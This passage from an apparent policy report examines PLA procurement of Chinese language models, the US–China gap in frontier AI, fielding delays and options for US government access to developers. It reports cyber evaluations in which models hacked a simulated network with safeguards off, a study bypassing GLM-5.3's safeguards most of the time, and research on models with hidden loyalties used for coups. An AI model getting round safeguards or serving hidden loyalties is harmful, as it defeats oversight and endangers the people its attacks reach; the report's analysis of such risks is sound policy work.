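Some vendors are also only loosely "private". Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Tengden's founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors they classify as nontraditional almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

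### What the PLA asks for

Award notices contain little information about how the PLA intends to use its purchases. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years to study those intentions. They translated the requests with a language model and then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

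One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to find American ships and submarines, to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to generate and detect deepfakes. Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander should do. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA sees such software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

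Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which suggests the military was experimenting. The requests were also surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities. Probasco and colleagues attribute this to a wish to reach commercial companies that had never worked with the military. A military that could order the engineers it wanted to work for it would have less reason to reveal its weaknesses to unfamiliar companies.

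This evidence is harder to check than the award notices. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual documents because the documents are sensitive. They also did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or served several purposes. Their work gives a good idea of the range of the PLA's interests, but not of how much it is spending on each.

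### Tenders that name DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM

Requests for particular language models became common in 2025. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of that year that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of this work. One of them was Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company that has clearance for classified projects and builds its machines around Huawei's chips.

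McFaul and Bresnick's newer CSET paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another sought one to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted DeepSeek for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. A fuller CSET study of the PLA's language model purchases was still forthcoming when they wrote in April 2026.

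In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported more cases, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. As early as October 2024, the PLA wanted to run GLM, a model family from the Beijing developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the PLA has also explored running Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks, and using AI to write medical records.

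The most worrying requests concern cyber ranges, which are replica networks where soldiers practise attack and defence. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models to provide "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases, so the two accounts may well describe one purchase. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

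Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power than its American rivals, which matters for drones that may lose contact with a data centre. But experts at an army artillery academy concluded that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous machines and that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA probably favours specialised models for intelligence work because it has recognised the limits of general-purpose ones.

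Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison measures speed, but a commander would also want to know how many of the assessments were right. Even the Chinese police, who have fewer security restrictions than the army, were mostly still running pilots in 2025 and using DeepSeek to draft documents.

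### Using a model without its maker

A tender that names DeepSeek does not show that DeepSeek took part. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) points out that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. An integrator, a company that assembles other firms' technology into a working system, can therefore download a model, adapt it to military documents, install it on a closed network and sell the system to the PLA. The developer need not receive any money or even know about the sale. By March 2026, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, far more than the company could track.

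State-owned companies and universities can also use DeepSeek's models for military work without the company's help. In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and drove itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to *China's next-generation weapons* in CTech. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help swarms of drones choose targets, according to BusinessWorld.

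Of the five forms of access, the PLA clearly has use of these models. The tenders provide no evidence of the other four. By downloading Qwen, a unit learns nothing about Alibaba's next model, and it has to fix problems without help from the people who know the current one best.

The PLA's AI also benefits from American developers' models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This does not show that OpenAI cooperates with the PLA, and the same caution should apply to a Chinese developer whose published model appears in a tender.

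American officials say that some Chinese developers cooperate with the military. In June 2025 an unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence work, and cited more than 150 mentions of the company in PLA procurement records. Those mentions cannot show whether DeepSeek was willing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the White House had accused Alibaba, in a memo, of giving the PLA technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it.

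The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu were in direct contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. A cyber unit would have good reason to visit, given an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (cited in the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

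The unit could download that model like anyone else, so its repeated visits suggest that it wanted something else, such as technical help or an early look at the next version. The visits could also have been sales meetings. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models and had an incentive to present the visits as sinister, though they expressed only "moderate confidence". Their report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence.

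### What the notices leave out

The public notices exclude classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. They also omit any invitation-only work that follows a public contract, so a vendor's later and larger sales may never appear. More than a quarter of the award notices in the CSET study list no price. The 2,090 with prices total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

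An award notice marks the beginning of a project, so it does not show whether the supplier delivered, the system worked, or soldiers used it after the demonstration. The rise in awards from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 is good evidence of growing demand, but much weaker evidence that the PLA is getting better at using AI.

### Fraud, purges and missing chips

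In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article for The Diplomat, Sun (2026) notes that the company was well connected. It had only 266 employees, but had won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts and boasted that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. Sun argues that short deadlines favour small, quick companies but also tempt them to exaggerate what they can do.

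SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that the research group Natto Thoughts found the PLA had suspended or permanently barred more than a dozen leading Chinese cybersecurity vendors since 2024, for misconduct in bidding rather than faulty products. The PLA has also penalized universities with long military ties. NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* reports that the PLA's Central Theatre Command permanently banned the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the leading contract winners in CSET's data, over accusations of manipulating bids.

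These bans probably reflect some mix of widespread cheating and better detection by the PLA. Each one leaves the military with one fewer supplier. Xi's purges have also disrupted the buying side, removing more than 100 senior officers, many of them over corruption in procurement. Sun suggests that this has helped private firms, because state-owned companies relied more on old relationships with the officers who were removed. That is plausible, but it can explain only part of private firms' success, because they were already winning many of the contracts before the latest purges.

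Private companies also face ordinary commercial obstacles. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company, quoted anonymously by Observatorio Global UDLAP, complained that the military controls costs strictly and takes a long time to buy anything. American start-ups say much the same about the Pentagon. Although the PLA's requests have deadlines of three to six months, a supplier may wait a long time before a request appears and again before a successful prototype leads to a larger order. McFaul and colleagues add that state-owned companies are still protected from competition for major weapons, where most of the money is.

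Chips are a more serious constraint. Some PLA units evidently want to use American chips, although many tenders require Chinese technology and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The United States does not allow H100s to be sold to China. In 2024 another unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer equipped with older Nvidia chips.

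A request does not prove that the chips arrived, and sixteen of them would fill only two ordinary servers. That is enough to run or adapt an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one. The PLA depends on American chips more indirectly, because Chinese companies used them to train many of the models it wants. McFaul and Bresnick infer that anything that slows those companies will eventually slow the PLA. According to Sun, the scarcity of American chips also has a side effect. It pushes private firms towards Huawei's hardware and state-controlled computing, which gives them more reason to prove their loyalty by working for the military.

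### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the update added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries and removed ten companies, bringing the total to 188. Tencent had joined the list in 2025, so the American government now officially regards three of China's most prominent AI companies as supporting the PLA (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had posted a version naming Alibaba and Baidu in February, but withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

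Putting a company on the Pentagon's 1260H list does not stop Americans from trading with it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that later laws limit the Pentagon's purchases from listed companies and bar it from giving contracts to firms that employ the same lobbyists as a listed company.

All three companies said the Pentagon had no basis for listing them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Alibaba sued two weeks later. The company said in its filing, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, that no board member had a military affiliation and that it built its products for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence".

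Alibaba's defence may be true without answering the Pentagon's concern. A company can publish a model designed for online shops and then see it appear in a tender for a military command system. A company does not have to make weapons to fall under the law, which also covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. That category is broad enough to include companies that receive certain kinds of state support for their technology, so Alibaba could belong in it even if it does not help the PLA use Qwen.

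Courts have reached different results in other companies' cases. One upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, and the law firm White & Case stresses how strongly judges defer to the government on national security. But in August 2026, another judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Alibaba has won only temporary relief from the lobbying restriction, Fortune (2026) reported in July. A listing is therefore an official accusation, and the strength of the evidence behind it varies by company.

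The list also omits most of the PLA's known AI suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data faced no US sanctions. Adding them would be hard because there are hundreds, and Sun points out that the owner of a small company can close it and reopen under another name.

### Commanded or bought

The CSET study has no comparable data for the United States, so it cannot show whether the PLA draws on universities and private companies more systematically than the American military does. Newspaper coverage of the study, including a report carried by Mint, suggested that the PLA does.

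Available figures suggest that the Pentagon spends more than the PLA on publicly disclosed AI contracts. Its share of federal AI contracts and similar agreements came to about $600 million in 2024, more than the combined value of the PLA's 2023 and 2024 contract notices that list a price. In 2025 it signed agreements with frontier developers worth up to $200 million each, about twice the total that the CSET study's 243 nontraditional vendors are known to have won in two years. These figures are not enough to conclude that the PLA spends less overall, because the two countries' data define AI differently and omit secret purchases, and a dollar buys more engineering in China.

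The more reliable difference is whom each military deals with. The Pentagon contracts directly with OpenAI and Google. It receives forecasts about models they have not yet built, and OpenAI's engineers may work alongside its staff. The PLA, as far as the notices show, mostly hires integrators to install models that anyone can download. It doesn't have to bargain over "any lawful use", but it may learn less than the Pentagon does about future models.

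The PLA therefore appears to buy AI from private companies rather than compel them to supply it, and much of what it uses was available for free before an integrator added a fee. Its units advertise contracts, compare bids, pay modest prices and punish suppliers who cheat. Secret orders to a company like Zhipu remain possible, though, because compulsion would leave few traces in a procurement database. The state also encourages developers to release free models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and public money has helped developers give their work away.

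This arrangement depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models. If they kept those models closed, as most American developers do, the PLA would have to negotiate with Alibaba and DeepSeek directly, or test how far its legal powers could compel them to cooperate.

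## Does weaker access make the United States less secure?

The argument that weaker access to AI developers endangers the United States has four premises:

1. Frontier AI now matters to military and intelligence power.
2. Washington has less access to its developers than Beijing has to its own.
3. More access gives a government more capability that it can actually use.
4. What China gains from better access outweighs the American lead in models and computing.

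If all four are true, the United States is losing ground to China because of how it deals with its developers. A more modest view is that more access would make the United States safer than it is now, whatever China does. That is true only if frontier AI matters, access turns into usable capability, and the extra access does not do more harm than good.

### Whether frontier AI adds to national power

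Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the best recent evidence on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls, without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, it had no weak path planted for an attacker to find.

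The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, released a few months earlier, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. That last caveat matters less for governments, because an intelligence agency with its own copy of a model would want the safeguards off too.

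These models still often fail against harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

Attacks outside the laboratory have changed less. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. So far, AI seems mainly to have made ordinary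 attacks faster and cheaper.

For intelligence agencies, the more important effect may be on research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, uses code-breaking as an example. A team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars and produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, so an agency can afford a method that nearly always fails. In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Thirteen months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses they had found in cryptography. These may not threaten military superiority either, but they are the sort of discovery that Los Alamos was worried about.

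Conventional forces change much more slowly. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. A better AI model may help a commander choose targets next month, but it will not add a submarine to the fleet. The premise is therefore true of cyber operations and intelligence today, but less true of most of what a defence budget buys.

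### Whether Beijing has better access

Generous and colleagues write that China already has "a tight integration between AI companies and the PLA". Public tenders suggest looser ties, since they mostly show integrators installing models that anyone can download.

Beijing has powers over developers that Washington ordinarily lacks, such as forbidding a founder to leave the country. But it is unclear whether Chinese officials know more than American officials do about what their own developers have built. The tests China requires before a public launch concentrate on political content. By contrast, Constantin reports that Britain's AISI spent four days in November testing the American model GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, without its cyber safeguards. China's launch rules do not require a test of this kind.

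The US government's knowledge of developers' work depends heavily on their goodwill, so its position looks worse if cooperation breaks down. An American developer that stopped talking to CAISI would break no federal law, and officials might have to wait for the model's release to learn what it can do. A Chinese developer could also withhold information, but it would have to consider what might happen to its executives if officials found out. The Chinese government therefore has more control over its developers, though not obviously more knowledge of their work.

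### Whether access becomes capability

Early knowledge of a model can improve security quickly if it leads to repairs. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview before similar models were available elsewhere, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The company did this voluntarily. A government that knew of such a model earlier could have used the extra weeks to repair its own systems.

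Even then, somebody has to install the repairs. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official whom Martin quotes, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical while defensive ones are political. If a hospital cannot take its computers offline for an afternoon to install the repairs, it gains little from the NSA's early access to a model.

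Running a model for military work raises different problems. Generous and colleagues complained that the defence establishment had "little ability" to use the most powerful models for many important needs. They mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. Their laboratory would benefit from the investment they recommend, but many of the Pentagon's suppliers say the same about procurement. Neither problem comes from a company refusing access. If Congress forced every developer to hand over its model weights, the Pentagon would still need secure data centres to run the models and people who knew how to use them. The complaint is probably less true now, because the Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

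Access adds capability when a developer's refusal is the actual obstacle. Anthropic's two limits kept the military from using Claude without restriction, and a power to override them would have removed that obstacle. But the government's two attempts to dictate terms to a developer in 2026 reduced capability. The June export controls took Mythos away from defenders who were using it, and the dispute over Anthropic's limits ended with the military moving off a model it liked. These are only two cases, and more careful officials might have done better, but the cases show that using power over a company can reduce usable capability.

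### How large the American lead is

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI compares the two groups on its own general index. AISI has estimated the gap in hacking ability, as has Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October.

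| Ability and source | Date | Open-weight models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 (93 days) |
| General, Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | The most capable at each time | 4 |
| Cyber, Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Cyber, AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |

The lead is longer in cyber, where early access by a rival would probably do the most harm. The measured lead also depends on the test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

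A lag measured on a single day can also mislead, because the lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. This applies to both countries, but Anthropic and OpenAI used such models to find the cryptographic weaknesses. The American lead may therefore be longer if unreleased models are counted.

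None of these estimates suggests that the lead is about to disappear. AISI measured a gap in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest range.

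In computing, the American lead is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Models need computing power to run as well as to train, so a country with seven times as much can set far more agents to work on a problem at once. But most of the American computing power serves private companies and their customers, so the complaint from Los Alamos about infrastructure can be true even though the United States has the most chips.

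The lead also serves as a warning period. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability, anyone can use it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Epoch AI used the same model to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. With better access to American developers, officials could have learned what was coming several months earlier, although this would not have stopped the model's release.

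### How fielding delays can cancel a lead

A country's developers can lead the world while its military uses a worse model than a rival's military does. Suppose American developers are L months ahead of Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese militaries take U and C months, respectively, to field a new model once a domestic developer has produced it. American forces get a new capability U months after an American developer produces it. Chinese forces get the equivalent after L + C months, because a Chinese developer has to match the model first. Chinese forces therefore get it earlier when L + C is less than U, or equivalently, when U − C exceeds L.

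If, purely for illustration, a new model takes nine months to reach the military in the United States and four in China, a model that an American company finishes on 1 January reaches American units on 1 October. If American companies lead Chinese ones by three months, a Chinese company matches the model on 1 April and the PLA has its version on 1 August, two months before the Americans. If the lead is six months, the PLA has its version on 1 November, a month after the Americans. Both leads are within the range of current estimates, so with these delays either military could be first.

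Nobody has published a good estimate of either delay, but some cases give an idea of their size. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret cloud. The military had about six months to replace Claude in 2026. The Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of release.

In China, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by March a PLA unit was seeking bids for a cyber range that worked with DeepSeek. The PLA's AI projects usually had deadlines of three to six months, so delivery would come five to eight months after R1's release if the winning bidder started immediately and finished on time. Those assumptions are optimistic, given how much fraud there is in PLA procurement.

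| American case | U | C | U − C | Exceeds a lead of 3? | Exceeds a lead of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 9 | 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud | 18 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing Claude | About 6 | 5 to 8 | −2 to 1 | No | No |
| The 30-day target | 1 | 5 to 8 | −7 to −4 | No | No |

The American delay varies far more than the estimates of the lead do, so whether weaker access makes the United States less secure depends mostly on how quickly the Pentagon can install what it buys. Legal power over developers has little effect on that speed. The longest delay in the table involved a supplier that wanted the business. The NSA reportedly deployed Mythos within weeks of its announcement, one of the shortest delays on record, even though the Pentagon had just designated the company behind it a supply-chain risk.

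The formula treats fielding as a single date, though one unit may have a model years before the rest of an army. It leaves out how well people use the model and how many copies they can afford to run. It also assumes that a newer model is better for the job. A model from last spring may translate intercepted calls perfectly well, while an agency hunting for unknown software flaws may gain a lot from getting a new model two months earlier.

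American companies' lead over Chinese ones may not give the United States the same lead over the PLA. PLA researchers have trained systems on the outputs of American models, so they do not always have to wait for a Chinese company to catch up. Early warning of a dangerous model can also help the United States even if no American soldier uses the model.

With these corrections, China's greater control over developers does not seem to outweigh the American lead. The argument would be sound if the Pentagon again faced delays of a year or more because developers refused access. At present, the evidence points to bureaucracy and infrastructure as the causes of delay. The more modest view is better supported, at least for inspection and disclosure, because a few weeks' notice of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would help American defenders regardless of the PLA's progress.

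### Diffusion, independence and the race argument

Some scholars doubt that being first to develop a technology matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which can take decades. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States was better at training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and that did more for its economy. Ding considers China weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them. If this is right, Washington should worry less about its access to OpenAI and more about whether ordinary staff, such as supply officers, can use even year-old models.

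Ding's argument is persuasive for economic strength and for most of what armies do, but less so for secrets. A state that discovers a weakness in a common encryption method can read other people's messages until somebody else notices the weakness, and it doesn't need many engineers to do so.

Another view is that American developers lead because the state leaves them alone. They can raise enormous sums from private investors, hire foreigners and abandon projects that don't work. Chinese officials delayed one of their country's best models by pressing DeepSeek to train it on Huawei's chips. This is good evidence that state direction can slow a developer, but the American lead has other causes, including access to the best chips, which Washington has restricted for China by law. It is hard to say how much of the lead greater government access would put at risk. A month of government testing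 on a finished model would probably reduce it only slightly, but letting officials choose a developer's research projects could reduce it a great deal.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the idea of the race itself. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments dropping safety rules to get ahead of a rival. The policy depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that being ahead without rules makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a country gives up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears, while the dangers, such as help with biological weapons, spread to everyone.

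The first objection is weaker than it looks. Each advantage disappears within months, but American developers keep producing new ones, and a country that is always four months ahead still has a lead. Much of the research Abiri relies on for the second objection concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. The third is more convincing. The Pentagon made nearly the trade Abiri warns about when its January memorandum put speed ahead of alignment, and models attacked real organisations during British tests, which shows that poor alignment is a practical problem. But none of this is an argument against government inspection. A law requiring safety tests before release would give officials more access and developers more rules, so Abiri could reasonably support it.

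### Soviet computing

The Soviet Union is a historical test case, because its government had every form of access to its computer industry. It owned the institutes and factories, chose their projects, and could use what they made without permission.

State direction worked in the early Soviet computer industry, when the state was the only customer and knew exactly what it wanted. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had one of Europe's first electronic computers running by 1951. In 1961, an experimental Soviet defence system guided by Lebedev's M-40 computer shot down the warhead of a ballistic missile, which the United States had not yet done.

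Soviet state direction worked much less well once computers became useful for nearly everything. In the late 1960s officials decided to base a new family of machines on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, partly so that Soviet users could run the software already written for it. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Historians disagree about whether the decision ruined a promising industry or the industry had already fallen behind, but copying IBM's old product was a poor way to overtake the company.

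State ownership did not make officials cooperate either. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters describes how rival ministries obstructed Viktor Glushkov's plan for a national computer network. In 1983 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. He said that American children played with computers, while his own ministry did not have one in every office.

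The lead, L in the fielding formula, had grown to several years, too long for any plausible difference in fielding delays to offset. This supports the view that a large lead matters more than access, but the American lead over China is only a few months. China has advantages the Soviet Union lacked, including competing private companies and a huge civilian market. Western export controls also handicapped Soviet engineers, as they do Chinese ones.

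The state also played a role on the American side of the comparison. In the early 1960s the military and the space programme were demanding customers that bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, which gave young companies the money to improve them. The Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers resemble that arrangement more than they resemble a Soviet ministry's control of industry, although the Pentagon is now a much smaller part of the market.

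### What more state access could cost

Each additional copy of a model is another that could be stolen. The NSA would be an obvious place to keep one, but in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. A month later, hackers whom the United States identified as North Korean used one of those tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had been able to issue a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited, but there is no equivalent remedy for a stolen model. Theft would also eliminate the American lead in that model, so in the illustration above the PLA would field it five months before American forces did.

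Developers' own computers may be no safer than the government's. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that protecting a model against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. Officials reduce the risk of theft when they help a company guard its weights and test the model on its premises, but they increase it when they take a copy away.

Domestic surveillance is a danger mainly if the government can compel suppliers to let it use their models. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, relying on a secret interpretation of a statute. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed it. An agency that promises to use a model only for lawful purposes may honestly rely on an interpretation of the law that a court would reject. A supplier's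 right to refuse is a weak protection, since other suppliers may agree, but a power to compel them would remove it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes the worry about executive power further. A leader who wants to rule unlawfully has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that do the same work could make those people unnecessary, particularly if the systems obey one person. Exclusive government access to the best models would increase this risk. But the paper also warns about the heads of AI companies, and government inspection is one of the few ways to find out whether a company has trained a model with hidden loyalties. Access shared among several agencies and visible to Congress would be much safer than the same access held by one office.

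The last harm is to alliances. After the 2013 revelations about US surveillance, the German government ended a network contract with Verizon, an American company. The June export controls applied the same restrictions to a British defender as to a Chinese spy. Close allies will hesitate to build hospitals and power grids around a product that the US government can switch off in an evening.

American officials have spent years urging allies not to buy Huawei's equipment, arguing that Chinese law obliges the company to help Chinese intelligence. If Congress imposed a similar duty on OpenAI and Anthropic, German officials could make the same argument about ChatGPT. They could also run a Chinese open-weight model on German computers, where neither the American nor the Chinese government could use an intelligence law to shut it off.

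## Policy options for closing the gap

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to give the government more access to frontier AI, but Congress had enacted none of the main bills by early December. The ideas range from simpler contracts to a national laboratory. They differ in the form of access they would add, the legal authority they need, and whether they would slow companies down or make them less willing to cooperate. Some protect against misuse much better than others, and few have support from both parties. Some people would leave the gap alone, and others think officials already have too much power over developers.

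### Better contracts, clearances and staff exchanges

The mildest option is to remove obstacles for companies already willing to sell to the Pentagon. Bowne recommends collaborative contracts, with the flexible terms that AI firms said they wanted. The Pentagon already has a similar arrangement, the "other transaction", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. It can use one to pay for a prototype and, if the prototype succeeds, order production from the same company without a new competition. The Pentagon used an other transaction for its $200 million agreement with OpenAI in 2025.

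The Pentagon can sign more of these agreements without a new law. But they are exempt from some rules meant to stop suppliers from overcharging, so the Pentagon risks paying too much.

Clearances, which took Anthropic 18 months, are harder to speed up. The government could start vetting companies before they have contracts, or let several small suppliers share one secure building. Either change would help start-ups more than OpenAI or Google, which already work on classified networks.

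Staff exchanges would help officials better understand what they are buying. An existing programme lets Pentagon employees work at private companies for up to two years, and company employees work at the Pentagon. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer. An official who has spent a year in an AI laboratory will probably grasp a new model's importance sooner than one who has only read reports. But someone who expects to return to OpenAI has a reason to favour its products, so exchanges need strict rules on which decisions a visitor may take part in.

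Congress is likely to add a little to this. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets Pentagon policy. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on hiring technical experts at DARPA and on the duties of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military.

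Easier contracting mainly improves the government's use of models. It addresses delays that occur even with willing suppliers, and few people oppose it in principle. It would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, and it gives officials no right to see an unreleased model.

### Reports from defence contractors

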